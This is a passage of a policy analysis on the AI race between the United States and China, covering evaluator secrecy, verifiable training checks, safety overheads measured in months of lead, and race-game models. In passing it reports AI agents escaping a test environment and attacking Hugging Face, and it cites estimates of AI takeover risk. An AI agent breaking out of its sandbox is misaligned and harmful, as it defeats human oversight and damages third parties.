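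Attackers already tried to break into METR in May, apparently for money. They probed its public systems, tried to log in with stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, which contained some sensitive model data by mistake. The attackers probed it in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered how to exploit it and believes they took nothing. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

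Staff can also leak information through what they say and do. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about calendar entries visible on meeting-room screens, rooms with poor soundproofing and bets on prediction markets. Even saying that METR does not have access to one model can help a listener work out by elimination which one it does have. Its researchers therefore give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the room knows which model they mean.

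AI companies also worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors, according to CNA. Evaluators with other business in the industry may have more opportunities to do so. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. They were concerned about independence, but the ties could also create another way for know-how to leak from the company.

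The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. If each of 20 people has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. But if hundreds of employees already know a company's secrets, admitting six more people adds little risk, unless they are easier targets or more likely to talk. Inspectors from a rival state would add more, since some of them might be intelligence officers.

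Strict secrecy can undermine evaluation. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may have formal access to staff and still learn little from them.

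### A check that answers only yes or no

American and Soviet negotiators found a way to limit what an inspection revealed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The later treaty limited access, and the United States devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

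A similar check on AI would confirm a claim about how a developer trained a model without showing anyone the model. One design works by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training:

1. The two sides agree on a rule before training starts, such as a ban on certain data or a limit on total computing power.
2. The developer divides the training run into short segments. At the end of each it saves a snapshot of the model, together with the data, code and random numbers it used.
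3. It calculates a fingerprint of every record and gives the list to the inspector. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the record, but does not reveal what the record contains.
4. After training, the inspector picks some segments at random.
5. The developer loads those records into a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The computer checks the fingerprints, repeats each segment from its starting snapshot, and tests whether it reaches the next one and obeys the rule.
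6. The computer reports "yes" or "no" and erases everything else.

If the developer has falsified a share f of the segments and the inspector picks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent of segments are false, an inspector who picks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The same inspector would probably miss a single false segment among 10,000.

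The next table shows what those 300 picks require for a 60-day training run. It assumes snapshots of 14 terabytes each, a plausible size for a model with a trillion parameters, and a sealed computer with a tenth as many chips as the training run used.

| Segments in the run | Storage for snapshots | Extra compute | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 30% | 180 days |
| 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 3% | 18 days |
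| 100,000 | 1,400 petabytes | 0.3% | 1.8 days |

More frequent snapshots reduce the check's time and compute but need much more storage. A developer could also finish sooner by using more chips. These figures leave out the time two hostile governments would need to agree on the sealed computer, and reaching that agreement might well take longer than the check.

The check would have serious gaps at present. Two runs of the same segment can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways or add them in a different order. The check therefore has to allow small differences, and a developer might be able to cheat within that margin. The check also covers only the run that the developer declares. To rule out a secret run elsewhere, inspectors would have to track chips or visit data centres, which brings back the original problem. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described methods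 for verifying the use of computing power as still at an early stage, and thought the methods would need to resist physical tampering.

One side might build the sealed computer with a way to fake a "yes" or to copy what passes through it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. The stored snapshots would be an attractive target, because they record exactly how the developer trained its model.

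Even single-word answers can reveal too much if an inspector asks enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among about a million possibilities, so a rival could estimate a model's size or the amount of its training data quite closely. The states would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

A cryptographic alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, needs no sealed computer. It lets the developer prove mathematically that it followed the rule without revealing its data or its model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing power than the training itself, so the method is practical only for models much smaller than those at the frontier.

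### When disclosure helps the discloser

Iraq shows that secrecy can harm a state more than disclosure. It had no banned weapons left, and a convincing inspection could have removed a reason for the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein had good grounds to fear inspectors, but refusing them led to his overthrow. A state that is developing AI more cautiously than its rival believes could face a milder version of this problem. If it cannot prove its caution, the rival may speed up to match a programme that does not exist.

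Coe and Vaynman's model largely rules out such benefits. It assumes that information exposed by monitoring cannot help the inspected state, because the state would already have revealed anything that helped it. That is reasonable for a secret weapon that would frighten an enemy, but not for a flaw the state has not found. METR learned about its exposed database from an independent security researcher, then took the system offline and paid a reward. OpenAI's pilot review helped the company in the same way.

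Flaws are easiest to disclose after the developer has fixed them. An evaluator can report a flaw privately to the developer, which fixes it before anyone publishes it. A rival that later reads the published report learns about a flaw that no longer exists, though it may learn something about where to look for others.

A leading state may also gain by sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a method for stopping agents from escaping their test environment, provided that it did not also make the rival's agents more useful.

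Reporting accidents to a rival is harder because it means admitting a weakness. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt call could stop China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The United States would have to admit that the agents had escaped and explain how to recognise them, but it would not have to reveal how they escaped.

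## How many months of lead does each cost take away?

A government might have to choose between a monitor that uses 20 per cent more compute and an inspection that could leak a training method. To compare them, it needs a common unit. Months of lead are a natural choice for a state in a race, though some costs convert into months much better than others.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States has produced every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. It also quoted David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected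 a gap of three to six months.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which can hide part of the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months for this, based on its writer's personal estimate, which makes the lead about nine months.

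The measured length of a lead depends heavily on which dates are compared. Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. The lead is about six months if counted from general availability to the co-founder's date, and 12 months if counted from February 2026 to IAPS's date.

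Those Chinese dates are forecasts, whereas most published leads are backward-looking. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a backward-looking lead is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. A forward-looking lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, which depends on future chips, staff and help from AI. A state considering a slowdown needs to know the forward-looking lead, but analysts can measure only the backward-looking one.

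The observed lead is shorter than America's advantage in chips would suggest. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from compute, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

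The 6.5 months that remain are close to the observed gap. But evidence about distillation is scarce, so IFP had to rely on cases such as experiments with the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of drafting, which means using a leader's models, methods and secrets to advance faster.

### What extra compute costs

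Suppose that every doubling of compute takes a developer equally far ahead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. A safety measure that needs a share x of extra compute to reach the same result uses up part of a doubling. In general, if a compute ratio of R gives a lead of M months:

months lost = M × ln(1 + x) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and x is 0.2 for an overhead of 20 per cent.

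Published estimates of R and M differ. The AI Futures Project combines a fivefold advantage with a lead of three to six months, which is the lead it expects in practice, after any drafting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. The table applies the formula to all three.

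| Extra compute | IFP (16 times the compute, 13 months) | AI Futures Project (5 times, 3–6 months) | Alexander (10 times, 12–24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 0.6–1.1 days | 1.6–3.2 days |
| 20% | 26 days | 10–21 days | 29–58 days |
| 25% | 32 days | 13–25 days | 35–71 days |
| 100% | 3.3 months | 1.3–2.6 months | 3.6–7.2 months |

The first row corresponds to Anthropic's filters against misuse and the second to OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Both figures are upper limits for those measures, because a developer that takes the compute from serving customers does not delay its next model.

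The loss also happens only once. A developer that runs a 20 per cent overhead for three years stays 26 days behind where it would have been, rather than falling another 26 days behind each year, because its compute relative to the rival's changes only at the start.

Setting aside a percentage of total compute for safety delays a developer more than adding the same percentage as overhead. If safety took a quarter of all compute, as ptd proposes for future models, three-quarters would remain for other work. The developer would need a third more compute to do the same amount of that work, a delay of about 1.3 months at IFP's rate. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. This 3.3-fold reduction would delay the company by about 5.6 months if progress depends on research compute in the same way as on total compute.

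Drafting can reduce these losses. If Chinese developers always close half the gap between their own unaided level and the American frontier, they gain less from drafting when the frontier slows. A 20 per cent overhead would then shorten the actual lead by 13 days rather than 26. If they gain a fixed 6.5 months whatever the size of the gap, the lead shrinks by the full 26 days. IFP's figures are consistent with both assumptions.

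### Alexander's estimate for safety rules

Alexander asked whether safety legislation could make the United States lose its lead. He considered bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. METR and Apollo Research already did similar tests on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for testing at a large company, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion for training a model such as GPT-6. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

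People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for possible future requirements, such as outside audits and checks on chip locations. With this 2 per cent taken away, an American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would be about 9.8 times as large. By his conversion of compute into time, the loss is three to six days.

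This is a reasonable estimate of the money and compute the rules require, but it treats delay as just another expense. If an audit on the critical path held up a model for three weeks, the developer would lose three weeks, however little the audit cost. Companies have also gone well beyond 2 per cent since he wrote, without a law requiring it. An overhead of 20 per cent on all research would reduce a tenfold advantage to 8.3.

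Alexander accepts that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that many such rules could accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10 per cent would double the cost and halve the advantage, which by his conversion would take away 3.6 to 7.2 months. He concedes that this might change the outcome of a close race, but considers chip exports a much larger threat. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, a loss of eight to 17 months by the same conversion.

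### What lost capability costs

According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or by about 15 a year if the trend is measured from April 2024. At these rates, gaining one point takes about 25 days. A safety measure that lowered a model's score by two points would set its developer back by about 50 days if the developer had to regain them at the usual pace. By IFP's figures, about 19 per cent more compute raises a score by one point.

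Other data from Epoch AI suggest that a point sometimes corresponds to less than 25 days. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points since January 2026. In an earlier comparison, it found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. At 25 days a point, the 8-point gap would take more than six months and the 7-point gap almost six.

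Part of the difference probably arises because models improve in jumps. Suppose the leader moves from 150 to 158 points in January and a follower reaches 151 in April. The follower is three months behind the first model to score higher, but it trails that model by seven points, equal to almost six months on the smooth trend.

The rate has also changed. Epoch AI found that the index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so before then each point took almost twice as long to gain.

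Individual scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.2's score of 152 has an interval from about 149 to 157. That is a range of 8.4 points, or about seven months at 25 days a point, which is as long as the whole American lead. The average lead is more reliable because it draws on many models, but comparing two individual scores could not reveal a one-point loss from a safety measure. A developer could measure such a loss more reliably by running the same tests on one model with and without the safeguard.

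### What delays cost

A month's delay can take away less than a month of lead if other work continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has an effect of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but counting the delay as six weeks of lost lead would still overstate its effect more than tenfold.

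In the model, making developers wait before they use a new AI model for AI research has a much larger effect. Starting in January 2027, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every small improvement in an AI model would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied in the same way, would delay these two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

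If American developers alone had to wait, 3.5 to 5 months would be a large part of a nine-month lead. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest why a shorter delay can reduce a lead more than a longer one. A wait that recurs with each improvement slows the research that produces the next, whereas most of that research can continue while a training run is postponed.

### What disclosure costs

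The expected loss from disclosure is the number of months a rival would gain from a leak, multiplied by the probability of the leak:

expected months lost = probability × months gained

If an inspection has a 10 per cent chance of leaking a training method worth three months of lead, the expected loss is 0.3 months, or nine days. If it has a 5 per cent chance of letting a rival steal the best model's weights, and the lead is nine months, the expected loss is about two weeks. A rival that copied the model would match it, but would still need its own research to go further.

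Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the results are much less reliable than those for compute. The expected loss of nine days is also a probability-weighted average, and the state will actually lose either nothing or three months.

American companies may have disclosed more through ordinary sales than through any inspection. If IFP is right that distillation is worth 6.5 months to China, they have given up that much of their lead by letting customers, and people posing as customers, use their models. An inspection with a 10 per cent chance of leaking the three-month method would take away an expected 0.3 months, about a twentieth as much. The two losses may overlap, because a rival gains nothing from an inspector's leak if it has already learned the same thing by distillation.

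Some safety measures reduce the chance of a leak. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Anthropic wanted its six-week delay partly to protect its weights better. If the delay shortens the lead by two to three days, and theft would erase a nine-month lead, the delay saves as much lead as it uses up if it lowers the probability of theft by about one percentage point. If it shortens the lead by the full six weeks, it has to lower that probability by about 15 points.

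### Holding back a release or holding back training

Chinese developers can benefit from American work in several ways. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage and distillation among the ways they try to make up for their shortage of compute. ChinaTalk adds that they can wait for prices to fall. Frontier developers pay heavily for new datasets and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and months later sellers often offer these to others at much lower prices.

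Knowledge also spreads without copying. Epoch AI mentions researchers gossiping, staff changing employers, and outsiders reconstructing work from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

A delayed release deprives followers of some of this help. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The American companies would keep their internal lead and might extend it. If they delayed training instead, Chinese developers would continue their own research and could still learn from the models already on sale.

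A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose the follower would be 13 months behind on its own, and recovers half of the distance between that level and the newest released model. A six-month delay then has these effects:

| | Lead of the best internal model | Lead of the best released model |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Release delayed by six months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
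| Training delayed by six months | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

When the leader delays release, its newest public model is only seven months ahead of the follower's unaided level. By drafting, the follower recovers half of that gap, or 3.5 months, which leaves it 9.5 months behind the leader's internal model. When the leader delays training, its internal model is also only seven months ahead of the follower's unaided level, so drafting reduces the lead to 3.5 months.

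In this example, anyone who compared public models would see the same 3.5-month lead in both cases, although the true leads would differ by six months. A government that judged the race by public benchmarks might therefore demand an end to a release delay that was increasing its true lead.

The benefit is smaller if followers have other sources. Spies and departing employees can reveal a method before the model is on sale, and a longer internal period gives thieves more time to take the weights. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, would also lose less than most from a delay. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If delays pushed more Chinese developers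 towards original research, those developers might eventually depend less on American models.

A release delay also adds little lead if companies can block distillation while selling their models. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI found that testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

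These safeguards work less well for programming. The customer's own computer usually edits the files and runs the tests, so the customer can see the model's actions even if its reasoning is hidden. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. Of the 16 million exchanges with Chinese developers that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on this kind of programming. Programming is also the skill that most helps AI speed up AI research.

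Events in November 2026 suggest that blocking distillation slows followers. The Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI) missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, partly because of more effective safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

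This evidence does not isolate the effect of drafting, because the developers faced chip restrictions at about the same time. Moonshot has also denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. And preventing others from copying a model on sale is a different policy from withholding the model, though both give followers less to learn from.

A leader that delays release loses sales that could have paid for more chips. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Delaying release also does not slow the development of dangerous abilities inside a company. It gives testers more time before the public can use a model, whereas Amodei wants more time before anyone has models at critical levels of capability.

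### Is the lead long enough?

Amodei treats the lead as the limit on how much democracies can slow down without an agreement. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if they slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". The extra year or two he would like for alignment research is longer than the present lead of seven to nine months.

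Anthropic, Amodei's company, argued in its paper *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies might extend their lead to 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. That would roughly cover the time Amodei wants and restore the 13 or 14 months by which ChinaTalk thinks China would trail without drafting.

Lifland replies that even this would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume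 development as slowly as it could without losing.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) links the time available for safety work to the risk that AI takes control from humans. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for this work. Plan B has a lead of one to three years secured by the US government, while Plan C has only one company's lead of two to nine months. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort on safety. He puts the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

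These are personal judgements, and the plans also differ in how hard companies and governments try, so the gap between 7 and 75 per cent does not measure the value of time alone. Today's national lead is about as long as the upper end of Plan C's range. A single company has less time if its nearest rival is another American company.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in months understates America's advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, a state can use compute to run more AI researchers and experiments, as well as more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. On this view, the United States could give up some of its lead and still be able to move faster later.

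That argument requires the United States to keep its chips and be able to use them together. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If three American companies split the American compute equally and China combined all of its own, each company's advantage would be threefold instead of ninefold. At IFP's rate, this would reduce the lead that compute provides from about ten months to five. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed.

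Qian doubts that any particular lead would make the United States willing to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a longer lead how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the debate is shaped less by benchmarks than by fear of China's other strengths, such as electricity and talent. Qian also thinks many claims about those strengths are misleading. For example, of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

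Even if Lifland and Amodei differ by a factor of two over the lead, their dispute could still be mainly about how much time safety needs. One of them thinks it needs a year or two and the other thinks it needs many years, so better estimates of the lead would not settle the dispute.

### Where months of lead mislead

The value of a month's lead depends on what the leader can do with it. When Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. That month's lead gave defenders time to repair flaws before a rival had a comparable model. A month between two models that neither defenders nor attackers could use to find such flaws would have been worth much less, but the conversion formulas give both months the same value.

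A country that leads in models may also not lead in using them. Alexander thinks China is willing to trail in models by a year or two while it puts AI into factories, robots and drones faster than the United States. A rule that discouraged American hospitals or small companies from using AI could help that strategy even if it didn't delay any frontier models.

The formulas are least reliable if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If both sides progressed three times as fast, a point on the ECI would take about eight days to gain, and a 20 per cent compute overhead would take away about nine days of lead instead of 26. But a six-week stop in progress would lose five points instead of fewer than two. If the gap in capability stayed the same, a nine-month lead would shrink to three months, and a six-week stop would use up half of it.

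The two sides might not speed up equally. If the leader's better models and larger stock of chips helped it more, its lead could grow even during a modest slowdown, as Parrack's argument implies. But a measure that held back the leader's AI researchers would then also slow the growth of its advantage. In Lifland's forecasts, a 14-day wait leads to a loss of two weeks by the first milestone and four by the second, so an estimate of the loss made at the start of the speed-up could be much too low by the end.

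## In what kind of race does each cost decide the outcome?

A nine-month lead may decide a race in which the first state to build a certain kind of AI gains power over all the others, but it matters much less if the two sides will still be competing in 30 years. Kokotajlo distinguished price, date and performance because he thought the importance of each depended on the kind of race. He sketched three scenarios to show how, though he did not present them as the most likely futures.

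### Races for a threshold, a market and strategic influence

In the scenario Kokotajlo calls FOOM, an AI system that reaches a certain level of ability very quickly becomes far more capable and far cheaper. The first project to reach that level wins, because the system gives its owner a decisive advantage. In Kokotajlo's example, a project loses because its system takes 100 days longer to build than its rival's, even though it is twice as capable at half the price. Extra expense matters little, because investors or a government would probably pay whatever the front-runner needed. Weaker performance also matters little, as long as the system can still reach the required level.

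In such a race, a delay makes the leader lose only if it is longer than the lead. A state seven to nine months ahead could accept Kokotajlo's 100 days, but a company two months ahead of its nearest rival could not. Since nobody can measure the lead to within a month or two, a government that believes in such a threshold has reason to resist even short delays.

In Gradual Economic Takeover, the world economy speeds up over several decades, billions of AI agents come to dominate it, and no single state or company holds most of the power. The AI designs with the best combination of price and performance spread furthest, and their values shape the future. A delay of a few months is almost irrelevant, but the effect of a small permanent overhead compounds. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 20 per cent a year while safety measures hold the other to 18 per cent, the faster one will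 be about 66 per cent larger after 30 years.

Final Conflict takes place in a similar economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade manoeuvring against one another through propaganda, shifting alliances and "cold" warfare. Good strategy matters more than wealth, so each faction wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price. Capability cost therefore decides the outcome. Kokotajlo gives the example of impact regularisation, which alters an AI design so that the system avoids having a large effect on the world. He suspects that such a system could compete well in an ordinary economy, but an adviser to a national leader has to have a large effect to be useful.

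Kokotajlo suggests hoping for a race that is neither very slow nor very fast. If the race lasts decades, developers try many designs, and small differences in price and performance matter more than luck. A faction that gives up something people value for a small saving may then win. If the race is too short, nobody finishes aligning their systems.

Experts disagree about which of these the contest between the United States and China resembles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which describes a race for a threshold. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. In the paper's own view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A state acts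 on its beliefs about the race, so it could refuse a harmless delay if it mistakes a long economic contest for a sprint.

### When the rival can copy or attack

Kokotajlo's scenarios leave out theft and attack, either of which can make disclosure the decisive cost. Suppose a follower does no research of its own and copies each of the leader's models six months after the leader finishes it. If the leader delays training by six weeks, the copy also arrives six weeks later, so the lead is still six months. But if an inspection reveals enough to cut the copying time to four months, the lead falls to four months for every model from then on.

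Real followers also do their own research, so a delay does reduce the leader's advantage. But Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The closer a race comes to that case, the more a state should prefer a slow safety measure to one that discloses information.

Disclosure can also provoke an attack. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. A state that learned its rival was close to such a system might strike first, even if its fear was mistaken. Secrecy is dangerous too, because states cannot count each other's AI systems as they count planes or missiles, so both sides may enter a crisis expecting to win.

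### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

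Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the most capable team is ahead of the next by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it.
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ to it.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking:

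leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. If the gap stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to 50 per cent.

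Bova and colleagues study how developers could lower enmity by pledging part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If developers value those causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize has the same effect as cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4. States would find such a pledge harder to make because they would have to share power as well as money.

### Why knowing the rival's position can raise the risk

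Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
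| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

A team that knows nothing about the gap has little reason to cut safety slightly, because a small cut is unlikely to change who wins. Both teams in these examples therefore choose full safety. Once they learn that they are nearly level, a small cut is enough to win, and each tries to undercut the other. If they learn instead that they are far apart, the leader can be careful, but it had already chosen full safety, so learning the gap can raise the risk in these examples but not lower it.

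A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. In the last row, both teams are weak often enough that sharing what they know lowers the risk slightly, but the risk is still higher than if neither team knew anything.

With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and full information, going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. This is a reason to be wary of treating the American side, which consists of several competing companies, as a single player.

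Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, so the model probably exaggerates the danger of a near tie.

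### Seeing whether the rival has slowed down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), is more favourable to transparency, because its players can keep reacting to each other. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, which is a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

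Suppose disasters arrive at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a pace that safety research can match. If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to that pace, and all-out racing is no longer stable. Between those limits, either that pace or all-out racing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

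In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for a brief period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, the leader loses only about 1.5 per cent of the value of racing from the start by doing this. The leader also loses its lead if pacing succeeds, because the follower develops at full speed until it draws level, and the two advance together only after that. A state that values being ahead for its own sake may therefore refuse to pace even if it fears a disaster.

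Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If outsiders see a model only after a lag of L, a firm that secretly speeds up can race for that long before its rival responds. It gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. In the middle range, pacing can therefore be sustained only while the lag is below some limit.

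The longest tolerable lag increases when disaster is more likely. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes it about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the actual lag by reporting on internal progress. Their analysis may understate the need for this, since it assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. But laboratories already use unreleased models in their research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

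The two models differ on transparency partly because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues study how rivals respond to learning who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh study how they respond to learning that one of them has sped up. An evaluator could confirm that a training run had stopped without publishing the AI model's test scores. This would support an agreement without telling the rivals how close they were.

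A leader might also disclose information on purpose. In the model of *The IAEA Solution*, a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, this deal prevents a race only if the gap between the leader and the follower falls within certain limits.

### A leader that stops and a follower that does not

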